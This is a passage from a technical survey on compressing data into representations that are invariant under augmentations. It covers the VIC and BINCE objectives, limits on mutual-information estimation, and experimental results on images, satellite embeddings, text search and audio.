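For ten fair coin flips, shuffling the record completely at random satisfies both conditions, and I(X;A(X)) is 2.706 bits, the entropy of the number of heads. If the augmentation instead swaps one randomly chosen pair of neighbouring flips, the classes stay the same, because repeated swaps can produce any order. But a single swap leaves most of the order intact, so I(X;A(X)) rises to 7.96 bits. Z must contain the full 10 bits to predict the original as well as A(X) does, because each augmented record gives a different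 set of probabilities for the original.

The second condition holds whenever equivalent inputs have the same distribution of augmented copies. Small rotations of a picture don't meet this requirement, because the rotated copy still shows roughly how the original was tilted. Dubois and colleagues argue that the condition probably holds in practice, because it only has to hold for equivalent examples within the dataset, and a dataset rarely contains any. The substitution is then exact for the training sample, but it may not be for new inputs. If no two images in a dataset of a million are equivalent, every image is its own class, and a 20-bit index of the images would be a perfect solution. Whether the encoder discards the right differences in a new photograph depends on how the network generalises.

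In theory, one should also augment new inputs before compressing them, since the encoder was trained for A(X) and not for X.

### Reconstructing the original

The first of Dubois and colleagues' two training objectives is the variational invariant compressor, or VIC. It has an encoder p(z|A(x)), an entropy model q(z) that assigns a probability to each representation, and a decoder q(x|z) that assigns probabilities to originals. For each training example x, the loss is the average of

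−log₂ q(Z) − β log₂ q(x|Z)

over random augmentations and any randomness in the encoder.

The first term is the length in bits of Z under an ideal code based on the entropy model's probabilities. The second is β times the decoder's log loss on the original. The decoder's average loss cannot be less than the Bayes risk R[X|Z], so training lowers an upper bound on the objective.

An ordinary neural compressor has the same two terms but reconstructs the same image it encodes, whereas VIC encodes the augmented image and reconstructs the unaugmented one. If the augmentation tilts a handwritten digit at random, storing the tilt uses bits but doesn't help the decoder, which learns to reconstruct the digit in its standard position.

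With unlimited data and unrestricted networks, any β above 1 leads to the lossless rate. As with a single deterministic label, the weighted objective jumps between storing nothing and storing the whole class. Dubois and colleagues mention the squared penalty as a remedy, but saw no difference in practice.

VIC's main weakness is that the decoder has to model whole images. For a photograph, most of the decoder's loss may come from H(X|M(X)), the detail within a class that a good representation leaves out. Errors in modelling that detail can easily outweigh the few bits that the prediction tasks need.

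### The entropy bottleneck

The first term of the VIC loss bounds the rate in two steps:

I(A(X);Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|A(X)) ≤ H(Z) ≤ E[−log₂ q(Z)].

The first gap is H(Z|A(X)), the randomness the encoder adds. The second is the divergence D[p(Z)‖q(Z)], which is zero if the entropy model q(Z) matches p(Z). An entropy bottleneck is the trained component that makes Z discrete, penalizes its code length and supplies the probabilities for encoding it.

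Dubois and colleagues use the entropy model from *Variational image compression with a scale hyperprior* (2018), which rounds each number in the representation and then turns the results into bits with an arithmetic coder. Rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot train a network through it. During training, the model adds uniform noise to the numbers instead. The statistics of one image can differ greatly from those of the whole collection, so the model also learns a representation of the probabilities that the coder uses, which lets it adapt them to each image.

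A practical compressor loses some bits that the theory does not count:

- **Random encoders.** An arithmetic coder spends bits on everything in Z, including random noise, so it uses H(Z|A(X)) bits more than the mutual information. Bits-back coding cannot recover them, because the receiver never gets the input that it would need to work out the encoder's random choices. General methods for sending a random Z at close to I(A(X);Z) bits exist, but Dubois and colleagues note that they take time exponential in that number. A deterministic encoder avoids the problem. At zero tolerance this costs nothing, because Z = M(X) is already optimal, but at a positive tolerance the best encoder may need to be random.
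- **Separate rounding.** In Cover and Thomas's example of normally distributed numbers, long blocks need only 0.73 bits per number to match the error of separate coding at 1 bit. A similar waste of 0.27 bits on each of 500 numbers would add 135 bits.
- **Single examples.** A file has a whole number of bits, and arithmetic coding adds up to about 2 bits per file. This hardly matters for a 1,000-bit image representation. If the task is only to tell ten equally common digits apart, even the best code for one label at a time averages 3.4 bits instead of 3.32.
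- **Training noise.** Uniform noise only imitates rounding, so the encoder that works best in training may not be the best one in use.

### Picking out the match

The second objective, bottleneck InfoNCE or BINCE, avoids reconstructing images. It adds an entropy bottleneck to InfoNCE, a standard loss in contrastive learning, which trains networks to recognise which inputs belong together. For one training example x, the procedure is:

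1. Augment x and encode the result to get z.
2. Compute the rate loss, −log₂ q(z).
3. Augment x again, independently, and encode the result to get z⁺, the positive.
4. Choose n other training examples, and augment and encode each one to get the negatives.
5. Give each of the n + 1 candidates z′ a score f(z′,z), and turn the scores into probabilities by dividing exp f(z′,z) by its sum over all the candidates.
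6. Compute the distortion loss, minus the base-two logarithm of the probability given to z⁺.
7. Adjust the encoder, the entropy model and the scoring function to lower the rate loss plus β times the distortion loss.

To recognise z⁺, the scoring function needs information that survives two independent augmentations. The rate loss trains the encoder to discard everything else. In practice, the representations of the other examples in the training batch serve as negatives, so each image has to be encoded only twice.

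BINCE has no image decoder to train, and Dubois and colleagues expect simple linear predictors to work well on its representations. But it produces no image that a person could inspect, and it needs many negative examples.

### What a contrastive loss can certify

Suppose someone puts the K = n + 1 candidates in random order. Let C be the list and J the position of the match. The lowest possible distortion loss is the remaining uncertainty about J,

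H(J|C,Z) = log₂ K − I(J;C,Z).

The list alone reveals nothing about the position, so I(J;C,Z) = I(J;Z|C). By the chain rule,

I(J;Z|C) = I(J,C;Z) − I(C;Z) = I(Z⁺;Z) − I(C;Z),

because Z is related to J and C only through the matching candidate. When both conditions on the augmentation hold, Z⁺ and Z are related only through the class, so I(Z⁺;Z) is at most I(M(X);Z). For any scoring function, we therefore have

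log₂(n + 1) − distortion loss ≤ I(M(X);Z).

The distortion loss cannot be negative, so n negatives can certify at most log₂(n + 1) bits. With 1,023 negatives the limit is 10 bits, and certifying 20 bits takes more than a million negatives. *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the same limit and predicts that, if the true information is higher, a powerful network will reach roughly the limit after a few passes over the data.

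Even below the ceiling, the estimate is lower than I(Z⁺;Z) by I(C;Z), which is positive whenever Z⁺ and Z share any information. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE estimates a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence and should not be used to estimate mutual information.

They also give a formula for a tighter ceiling, but it is wrong. It implies that four candidates can certify at most 1.19 bits when the true value is 2. If Z⁺ and Z are identical, with four equally likely values, the true information is 2 bits, and the only unavoidable loss comes from negatives that equal z. With three negatives this loss averages 0.68 bits, so the estimate can reach 1.32. With 1,024 equally likely values and 1,023 negatives, the same calculation gives a maximum of 9.17 bits, slightly less than the true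 10.

The ceiling also affects what a compressor learns. Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely classes and BINCE trains with 1,023 negatives. Merging the classes in pairs reduces the rate by 1 bit but raises the contrastive loss by only about 0.001 bits, because a negative still rarely has the same representation as z. Merging therefore lowers the objective unless β is above about 1,000. With the exact distortion, merging would add 1 bit of loss, so any β above 1 would keep the classes separate.

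Ryu and colleagues modify InfoNCE by adding the possibility that none of the candidates matches. This determines the absolute scale of the scores, so the average log score of matching pairs can be used to estimate mutual information. The estimates became much more accurate, but the learned representations did not become more useful for classification.

### Limits on any estimate from samples

A cleverer estimator cannot remove the difficulty altogether. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that with at least 50 samples, the bound it reports is at most

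2 ln N + 5 nats

with probability at least 96%. For a million samples this is 47 bits. To certify 1,000 bits, one would need more than 10¹⁴⁹ samples.

The proof relies on the birthday paradox. Suppose 1,000 samples are all different. They could come from a source with infinitely many values, but a source with 100 million equally likely values would also give 1,000 different samples 99.5% of the time. The samples do not rule out the smaller source, so a cautious estimate cannot exceed its entropy, 26.6 bits. McAllester and Stratos construct such a source for any distribution by replacing its rare values with a limited number of equally likely ones.

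The limit applies to lower bounds that make no assumptions about the distribution. Upper bounds on entropy are not subject to it, because one can estimate the average code length under a fixed model from an ordinary sample. A neural compressor's rate is therefore easy to measure on new images, even when it is thousands of bits.

Distortion is harder to measure. VIC's reconstruction loss gives an upper bound on H(X|Z), but finding the loss on the class requires subtracting H(X|M(X)), which nobody knows for photographs. For BINCE, the bound is

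R[M(X)|Z] ≤ H(M(X)) − log₂(n + 1) + distortion loss.

If H(M(X)) is 20 bits and there are 1,023 negatives, the contrastive loss cannot guarantee a distortion below 10 bits, even for a perfect representation. Training can reduce the distortion even when we can't tell from the loss how large it is.

### Contrastive learning without a rate term

Ordinary contrastive learning leaves out the rate loss, so its objective doesn't explicitly penalise keeping extra information. If the scoring function is flexible enough, an encoder that keeps the whole input can do as well as one that keeps only the class. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* about objectives that maximise the information shared between two views of the same thing, since any invertible encoder can reach the maximum.

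Dubois and colleagues treat CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, as BINCE without the entropy bottleneck, where the augmentation replaces an image with its text or a text with its image. One can add the missing rate term later by freezing CLIP and training an entropy bottleneck on its output.

The equivalence classes are less clear for CLIP, which pairs images with captions. If every image could have the caption "an image", all images would be equivalent, but Dubois and colleagues consider this unlikely because the dataset is finite. They suggest that CLIP avoids the opposite problem, in which no two images share a caption and none are equivalent, because its text encoder gives similar captions nearly the same representation.

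Federici and colleagues' own method, the multi-view information bottleneck, does penalise unnecessary information. It starts from two views V₁ and V₂, such as a photograph and a sketch of the same object, or two augmented copies of one image. They assume that the views are mutually redundant for the target, meaning that someone who has either view learns nothing more about Y from the other:

I(Y;V₁|V₂) = I(Y;V₂|V₁) = 0.

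The information that a representation Z₁ keeps about its own view then splits into two parts:

I(V₁;Z₁) = I(V₁;Z₁|V₂) + I(V₂;Z₁).

The first part is specific to V₁ and cannot help predict Y, so it is safe to discard. The second is shared with the other view and might be needed. With Z₂ as the representation of V₂, the training loss is

−I(Z₁;Z₂) + β D,

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoders' distributions p(z₁|v₁) and p(z₂|v₂), taken in both directions. The divergence in the first direction is at least I(V₁;Z₁|V₂). If the encoder puts a detail into Z₁ that does not appear in V₂, the two distributions differ and the penalty grows.

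BINCE penalizes all the information in Z, whereas this penalty applies only to information the views do not share. If the views are two independent random shuffles of the same ten coin flips, they share only the number of heads. An encoder that keeps only this count has zero penalty and the largest possible shared information, so it is optimal for every positive β. The method therefore targets the lossless representation and cannot trade accuracy for fewer bits when the augmentation is ideal. If the views are identical, all their information is shared, so none of it can be safely discarded.

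The multi-view bottleneck also has no entropy model, because Federici and colleagues wanted representations that ignore nuisances and need few labels, rather than small files. To store Z₁, one would still have to quantize and encode it. They estimate I(Z₁;Z₂) with InfoNCE or a similar lower bound, so the limits on estimation apply here too.

### Other ways to compute the tradeoff

VIC replaces unknown distributions with trained models, which is one of three approaches that Wu and colleagues compare in their 2026 survey. A second trains a separate network, called a critic, to estimate the mutual information while the encoder tries to reduce it. The third removes the encoder from the problem. For a fixed distortion function d and a distribution Q over codewords, the best encoder is proportional to Q(z)·2^(−βd(x,z)), as in the information bottleneck equations. Substituting this encoder leaves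 a problem in Q alone, known as the dual form:

minimise −E_X log₂ E_{Z∼Q} [2^(−βd(X,Z))].

One trains a network to generate codewords from random noise and estimates both averages by sampling. The table summarises Wu and colleagues' comparison for a batch of B inputs.

| Approach | Work per training step | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled distributions | B | Models too simple for the true distributions |
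| Critic | B × number of critic updates | Rare samples dominate an average; unstable training |
| Dual form | B × number of sampled codewords | Rare samples dominate an average |

The dual form works best at low rates. At 20 bits, only about one in a million randomly drawn codewords suits a given input, so a smaller sample will usually miss the codewords that determine the average.

NEIRD, a dual method from 2025, addresses a problem close to the augmentation problem. The encoder receives only a noisy observation of the source, but distortion is measured against the source itself. With augmentations, A(X) is the observation and X is the source. NEIRD uses one network to predict the expected distortion from the observation and the codeword, and puts that prediction into the dual form. It trains this network together with the one that generates codewords. In tests reported by Wu and colleagues,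 NEIRD came close to the theoretical curve or bound except at high rates.

Another 2025 method describes Q by an energy function, with lower energy for more likely codewords. The same function determines the encoder, but training requires slow random sampling because the probabilities are hard to normalise. Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues published a constrained version of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the classical iteration for computing rate-distortion functions. It works only when the inputs and codewords are few enough to list, so it can handle coin flips but not photographs.

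These methods estimate the best possible tradeoff, usually with random encoders. A designer can use them to judge how far a compressor is from the limit, but still needs a quantizer and an entropy model to produce a file.

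## How close do trained compressors come to the minimum?

Measuring how far a compressor is from the minimum rate requires knowing H(M(X)), which is unknown for most real data. Dubois and colleagues therefore tested their two training objectives, VIC and BINCE, on simple data with known symmetries before trying photographs. In each experiment they trained a compressor, froze it, trained a predictor on its output, and evaluated both on new data.

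Their measurements differ from the quantities in the theorem in two ways. The measured rate is the average code length under the entropy model, which is less than the size of a real file. The measured loss is usually the error rate of a trained classifier, whereas the theorem uses the log loss of the best possible predictor.

### Points in the plane

The first test used random points from a banana-shaped distribution, with tasks that ignore rotations about the origin. An ordinary neural compressor divided the plane into small patches. VIC divided it into rings around the origin, so it used no bits to encode direction. Dubois and colleagues compared the two over a range of rates by computing the area under each curve of rate against distortion, where a smaller area is better. The area was 48.1 for the ordinary compressor and 35.8 for VIC, a reduction of about a quarter, although they describe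 the gain as "around 70%".

When the tasks ignored horizontal position instead, VIC needed 2.93 bits and the ordinary compressor 4.86, at nearly the same error.

This test was easier than learning from augmentations alone, because Dubois and colleagues gave VIC's decoder the maximal invariant as its target. The test also can't measure how far VIC is from the lossless minimum, because that minimum is infinite when the distance from the origin is continuous.

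### Handwritten digits

The best test of the theory used MNIST digits and an unusual augmentation that replaces each digit with a random training example of the same label. The equivalence classes are then the ten labels, so the minimum is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. VIC reached 5.7 bits and BINCE 5.9, both more than 70% above the minimum. Still, the excess is only about 2.5 bits, and neither method had a formula for the label.

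This augmentation requires labels, and anyone with them could instead train a classifier and store its predictions. Dubois and colleagues also tried ordinary augmentations, which rotate, shift, shear and rescale the digit by random amounts. The table gives the results, each from a single training run.

| Augmentation | VIC, bits | VIC accuracy | BINCE, bits | BINCE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
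| Small changes | 185.3 | 96.2% | 256 | 95.3% |
| Larger changes | 79.0 | 97.9% | 131 | 97.8% |
| Another digit with the same label | 5.7 | 99.1% | 5.9 | 97.8% |

As the theory predicts, the rate falls when the augmentation destroys more information about the input. Accuracy does not drop, because all three augmentations preserve the label.

It is unclear how much of the 79 bits is unnecessary. A compressor that ignores only rotations, shifts and similar changes also has to preserve stroke shapes and anything else those changes don't affect, so its minimum is higher than 3.3 bits.

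Dubois and colleagues compared joint training with staged training, in which they first trained the encoder without a rate penalty and then added an entropy bottleneck. At similar accuracy, staged training raised VIC's rate from 79 to 477 bits and BINCE's from 131 to 358. An encoder trained without a rate penalty apparently spreads information in ways that a later compression step cannot undo.

### Small photographs

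STL10 contains 96×96-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. Dubois and colleagues augmented both the training and the test images with crops, flips and colour changes so that the assumed invariance held. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method. The table compares the compressors at the lowest classification error each reached. The reference is PNG, a lossless format, which gave a classification accuracy of 80.8%.

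| Compressor | Times smaller than PNG | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 3 | 0.7 |
| WebP | 13 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary neural compressor | 63 | 21.0 |
| VIC, predicting from reconstructed images | 269 | 25.1 |
| VIC, predicting from Z | 175 | 16.1 |
| BINCE | 121 | 0.0 |

BINCE made the images 121 times smaller than PNG with no loss of accuracy. The paper gives conflicting units for the absolute sizes, but the ratio is the same throughout. VIC did badly. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to its encoder, which averages over all positions in the image and so loses the layout needed for reconstruction. Removing the averaging step helped considerably in preliminary tests.

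None of these rates is likely to be close to the minimum. In a separate comparison on STL10, a simpler entropy model reduced the rate from 935 to 599 bits with almost no change in the loss. The main experiments used the model with the higher rate.

### A compressor built on CLIP

In their largest test, Dubois and colleagues froze CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. CLIP turns any image into 512 numbers. They then trained an entropy bottleneck to round and encode those numbers, using a fairly small collection of everyday photographs, and applied the same compressor to eight datasets they had not trained it on. The table shows six of them.

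| Images | JPEG, bits | Compressed, bits | Ratio | Accuracy, uncompressed CLIP features | Accuracy, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 1,104 | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| Pets | 181,000 | 1,210 | 150 | 89.7% | 89.5% |
| Cars | 192,000 | 1,470 | 131 | 80.8% | 79.6% |
| Tissue under a microscope | 96,000 | 1,490 | 64 | 84.5% | 80.9% |
| STL10 | 47,100 | 1,340 | 35 | 98.6% | 98.7% |
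| CIFAR10 | 10,500 | 1,410 | 7 | 95.3% | 95.2% |

The ratio to JPEG varies from 7 to 1,104 mostly because the JPEG files vary in size. CIFAR10 images are 32 pixels on each side, while ImageNet contains large photographs. CLIP resizes every image to the same dimensions and always produces 512 numbers, so the compressed size hardly changes. The factor of 1,104 therefore depends largely on how ImageNet stores its pictures. A more informative comparison is with CLIP's own features, which take about 15,200 bits. The entropy bottleneck made them 11 times smaller, with a loss of 0.2 points on ImageNet.

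The loss on the tissue images was 3.6 points, and it was still 1.8 points at a higher rate of 2,610 bits, even though no two images with different labels received the same code. The entropy bottleneck was probably a poor match for these images because it learned from everyday photographs which differences to round away.

Nobody knows the minimum for natural images. The classes would have to group all pictures that could share a caption, and no one can list these classes or calculate their entropy. Sampling does not help much, because a cautious lower bound from a million samples cannot exceed about 47 bits. Storing an image's labels for all eight classification tasks would take at most 44 bits, about a thirtieth of the 1,350. The remaining bits may be useful for other tasks or wasted, and these experiments cannot separate the two.

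The CLIP compressor probably uses more bits than it needs. It was trained in stages, which on digits took between 2.7 and 6 times as many bits as joint training. Joint training would have required CLIP's original data. The entropy bottleneck was also trained to minimise the error in CLIP's 512 numbers instead of the contrastive loss, so its training did not reward discarding numbers that are irrelevant to captions. Actual files are also larger than the theoretical rate implies. On STL10, a simplified version of the compressor had a theoretical rate of about 1,400 bits, but its files averaged about 1,700.

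The choice of augmentation also affected the results. Dubois and colleagues compared CLIP with SimCLR, a contrastive model that uses crops, flips and colour changes instead of captions. Both models had the same network architecture. CLIP's features took fewer bits on all eight datasets, for example 2,108 against 2,811 on ImageNet, where accuracy was about the same. On cars, CLIP's accuracy was 68.0% and SimCLR's was 29.6%, but SimCLR was more accurate on tissue (81.4% against 78.6%) and CIFAR10 (78.6% against 65.5%). The two models also learned from different data, so captions may not explain all of these differences.

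The advantage shrank on images that are rare on the internet. On telescope images of galaxies, where the tasks were 37 questions about galaxy shape, the CLIP compressor needed about 30% fewer bits than WebP. Its prediction loss was 0.011, compared with 0.010 for WebP and 0.007 for lossless PNG. A BINCE model that Dubois and colleagues trained on galaxy images used over five times as many bits as the CLIP compressor and predicted slightly worse. In this case, joint training on galaxy images did not make up for having a much smaller training set than CLIP's.

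### Fewer bits per photograph

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Beyond Pixels*, compressed the 768-number features of a larger CLIP model. They divided the encoder's output into short groups and replaced each group with the closest entry in a shared, learned list, rather than rounding each number separately. They then classified each image without further training by finding the class name whose CLIP features were most similar to the image's. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with uncompressed features.

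| Bits per image | Pets | Caltech101 (objects) | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| 800 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,200 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A loss of around one point or less still takes 1,000 to 2,000 bits, about as many as the 2021 compressor used. The two figures are not directly comparable because a classifier trained on compressed features can adapt to the distortion, which Shen and colleagues' classifier could not do.

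On pets, coding numbers in groups gave 83.6% accuracy with 400 bits, while rounding each number separately took 2,304 bits to reach the same accuracy. Shen and colleagues also compared their compressor with a more demanding baseline than high-quality JPEG, a neural image codec at a low quality setting. On pets, the codec took 28 times as many bits as their compressor, for slightly lower accuracy. This is still a large saving, but much less than a factor of 1,104.

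### Satellite images

Such representations suit satellite archives, which hold petabytes of images that people keep using to answer new questions. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that summarises a year of observations of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers. At 8 bits per number, each summary takes 512 bits, a sixteenth of the size of the next most compact learned representation in the paper's comparison. Reducing each number from 32 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on accuracy.

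They tested the representation on 15 tasks, including crop types, tree genera and evaporation, with at most a few hundred labelled examples per class. Errors were on average 24% lower than with the best alternative for each task, but the gains varied widely. For evaporation, predictions from the representation explained 58% of the variation (R² = 0.58), while no alternative explained more than 20%. For the land's heat emission, they explained 72%, compared with 69% for the best alternative.

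These comparisons show that 512 bits can do better than much larger representations. They don't give the excess risk, because calculating it would require knowing the best possible prediction from the original observations. The number of bits needed also depended on the task. When Brown and colleagues varied the size and noise of the representation, tasks with many classes, such as 39 tree genera, tended to do better with more numbers and less noise. With only one or ten examples per class, extra noise often did no harm and sometimes helped.

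Users do not always get the small format. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) notes that the downloadable map tiles store each of the 64 numbers in double precision, which takes 4,096 bits per square instead of 512.

A public competition in 2025 tested whether a representation can serve tasks its designers do not know. *NeuCo-Bench* (Vinge, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that contestants had to reduce each stack of satellite images to 1,024 numbers without being told what they would be used to predict. Each stack covers four seasons and 27 radar and optical channels, and contains about 7,000 times as many numbers as the representation. This factor is a ratio of numbers, not bits, and at 32 bits per number the representation would still take about 33,000 bits.

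*Geospatial Foundational Embedder* (2025), a winning entry, combined the outputs of four large models after compressing each output with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard linear method. The team also tried trained autoencoders, but these did more damage to the predictions.

Vinge and colleagues also ran their own comparison at the same size, 1,024 numbers. The table gives R² for TerraMind, a model pretrained on several kinds of satellite data, and for features from a neural codec trained to reconstruct images. An R² below zero means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

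| Task | TerraMind | Codec features |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Forest | 0.91 | 0.26 |
| Corn and soybeans | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Cloud cover | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Average summer heat in cities | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Average plant biomass | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Variation of heat within cities | 0.23 | −0.11 |

With the same number of stored values, the choice of what to keep made a large difference on every task. Some of the low scores may reflect targets that are hard to predict from satellite images at all. Larger representations sometimes did worse. The best possible predictor could ignore the extra values, but Vinge and colleagues used linear predictors trained on a few thousand examples, which can do worse when they have more values to fit.

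Codecs that reconstruct the whole image can also preserve task performance at lower compression. *TerraCodec* (2025) reports that models lost less than one percentage point on land-cover and flood-mapping tasks when a neural codec made the images up to 380 times smaller. With heavier compression, they lost 3.4 points on land cover and 2 points on floods. Unlike a single list of numbers for the whole image, the reconstruction also shows which pixels are under water.

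### Text search

Search engines represent each document by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for the documents whose embeddings are closest to that of the query. This is a demanding use of a compressed representation because a search may have to distinguish any document from its nearest neighbours, whereas a classifier can treat thousands of documents as equivalent.

*Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) compares two ways to shrink embeddings: keeping fewer numbers and storing each number less precisely. The table shows how much of the original search performance remained.

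| Numbers kept | Bits per number | Total bits | Search performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32 | 32,768 | 100% |
| 1,024 | 8 | 8,192 | 100% |
| 256 | 8 | 2,048 | 92% |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 49% |
| 64 | 8 | 512 | 66% |
| 256 | 1 | 256 | 13% |

Sixty-four numbers at 8 bits each did better than 1,024 numbers at 1 bit each, with half the storage. The 1,024-bit code therefore scored low because of how it uses its bits, and its score is not evidence about the minimum. An average over tasks can also hide a larger loss on one of them. In another of the paper's comparisons, one-bit codes kept 85% of performance averaged over all tasks but only 63% on search.

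The loss is smaller in a broader test. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) covers 33 models and 551 search tasks, and scores the quality of the top ten results from 0 to 100. Storing 8 bits per number lowered the average score by 1.95 points, and storing 1 bit lowered it by 6.50. Re-ranking the best 100 results with the original embeddings reduced these losses to 0.09 and 0.93 points. Searching this way is faster, but it saves no storage because the originals must be kept.

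*When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) measures how often quantization reverses a decision about which of two items is closer to a query. On average over four datasets, one-bit codes reversed 36% of all decisions and 47% of the closest ones, which is almost as bad as guessing. Four-bit codes reversed 2.1% of all decisions and 10.1% of the closest ones. A code that quantized numbers in groups reversed 22% with only 64 bits per item, so grouping again gave better results than rounding numbers one at a time.

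An encoder can be much more selective if the task is known. Roque, Dufrène and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Semantic Communication for General-Purpose Networks*, compressed text embeddings for a single task, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. The type of a question takes at most 6.3 bits to encode. At every size they tested, an encoder designed for this task gave better accuracy than one that was not.

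### Questions about sound

Most of these studies report an average score or one score per task, but the theory sets a limit on the worst task. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (Ivry, 2026) applies such a limit to models that answer questions about recordings. The user divides the questions into families, such as speech or music, and sets the largest acceptable increase in error for any family. Ivry set it at five percentage points.

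One test used EnCodec, a neural audio codec, at 1.5 kilobits per second, so a 30-second recording took 45,000 bits. The error rate of the model Qwen2-Audio rose 2.99 points overall, which is within the tolerance, but 25 points on questions about the speaker's emotion. Another model, MiniCPM, lost 3.02 points overall and 20.21 points on detecting non-verbal sounds.

Different compressors increased the error on different questions. The table gives the increase in Qwen2-Audio's error, in percentage points, on another set of 5,580 recordings. Two of the settings keep evenly spaced one-second pieces of each recording and drop the rest.

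| Compression | All questions | Speech | Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 80% of the pieces | 5.23 | 8.59 | 4.18 |
| Keep 95% of the pieces | 2.46 | 4.67 | 1.51 |
| EnCodec at 3 kilobits per second | 2.63 | 0.45 | 4.98 |

The last two settings look almost equally good on average, but dropping pieces mostly harms answers to questions about speech, perhaps because a missing second can remove a word. EnCodec preserved speech well but damaged other sounds more. In these confirmation tests, Ivry could not show with statistical confidence that any of the selected compressed settings met the tolerance for every family.

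These compressors were not trained using an invariance, and the errors also increase because the models handle unfamiliar sound poorly, so these results are not estimates of the minimum rate. Ivry shows how much a compressor could save if it had the question first. Suppose a recording contains two independent facts of 3 bits each, and a user will ask about one of them. A compressor given the question needs 3 bits, while one that must run before the question arrives needs 6.

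## What is lost when a task breaks the assumed invariance?

The tolerance δ limits the loss on invariant tasks, but a user may later ask about a difference that the designer chose to discard. Under log loss, the additional loss on such a question has an exact formula.

### The price of a broken invariance

Suppose the encoder computes Z from M(X) alone, possibly with independent noise. For any target Y, invariant or not, the excess risk under log loss is I(Y;X|Z). X determines M(X), so the chain rule splits the excess into two parts:

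I(Y;X|Z) = I(Y;M(X)|Z) + I(Y;X|M(X),Z).

Given M(X), Z contains only noise, so it drops out of the last term:

R[Y|Z] − R[Y|X] = I(Y;M(X)|Z) + I(Y;X|M(X)).

The first term is the loss from storing the class imperfectly. It is at most H(M(X)|Z), and therefore at most δ, even when Y is not invariant. The second term is the information about Y in the differences between members of a class. It is zero for an invariant task. For any other task it is a lower bound on the loss, and because it does not depend on Z, neither storing M(X) more accurately nor using a better predictor reduces it.

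The floor is at most H(X|M(X)), and it reaches this value when the task is to reconstruct X. The symmetry saves this same number of bits, so a task outside the family can lose as many bits as the symmetry saves.

For example, suppose an archive contains pictures of cars that differ only in colour and model, with eight equally common models. Of the cars in each of the first four models, 90% are red and the rest are yellow. For the other four models, the proportions are reversed. Storing both model and colour takes 3.469 bits. A designer who expects no questions about colour stores only the model, which takes 3 bits.

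Someone then asks for the colour. The picture shows it with certainty, but the best forecast under the model gives the likelier colour a probability of only 0.9. The excess risk is 0.469 bits, exactly the number of bits the designer saved, and the best guess is wrong 10% of the time. If the archive also erases one record in ten, which corresponds to δ = 0.3, the first term adds 0.053 bits, for a total of 0.522 bits.

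A task can also depend only slightly on colour. Suppose red cars need repainting within ten years with probability 0.6 and yellow ones with probability 0.4. The floor for predicting repainting is then 0.01 bits, so the broken invariance hardly matters.

Real encoders usually keep some of the differences between inputs in the same class. If Z contains some of these differences, the second term is I(Y;X|M(X),Z), which can be lower than the floor. The extra bits are unnecessary for invariant tasks but may help with unexpected ones.

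### Evidence that augmentations remove useful information

In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of a single augmentation, random rotation by multiples of 90 degrees. They trained MoCo, a contrastive model, with and without it on about 125,000 photographs in 100 categories. They then froze the network and trained linear classifiers for two tasks, naming the object in an upright photograph and identifying which of four angles a photograph had been rotated by.

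| Training | Angle correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| Random rotation | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Random rotation, same angle for both copies | 45.5% | 78.1% |
| Random rotation, with a separate output that keeps the angle | 65.2% | 80.2% |

Adding rotation to the assumed invariances lowered accuracy on the angle task by 17.8 points, to 43.3%. Some information about the angle remained, since random guessing would be right 25% of the time. By Fano's inequality, this accuracy requires the representation to keep at least 0.11 of the 2 bits that describe the angle. It may contain more information than a linear classifier can use. Object recognition also got slightly worse, perhaps because some objects usually appear the same way up.

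Colour and texture can matter in the same way. On a test with 1,010 species, Xiao and colleagues got 38.5% accuracy from features trained to ignore colour, rotation and texture changes. Adding features that keep colour raised this to 42.9%, although some of the gain may come from having more features. More generally, *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) describes invariance as counter-productive when orientation, colour, texture or fine structure carries the signal.

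The theory of contrastive learning contains a term that matches the floor. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, consider two views of the same data, V₁ and V₂, and a task whose input is V₁. They prove that a representation containing only what the views share loses

I(V₁;Y|V₂)

bits about the target. If the augmentation is ideal, V₂ reveals only the class of V₁, and this is the floor with V₁ as the input. The proof assumes that a representation can isolate the shared information exactly. This is not always possible, as with coin records in which the augmentation swaps one pair of neighbouring flips.

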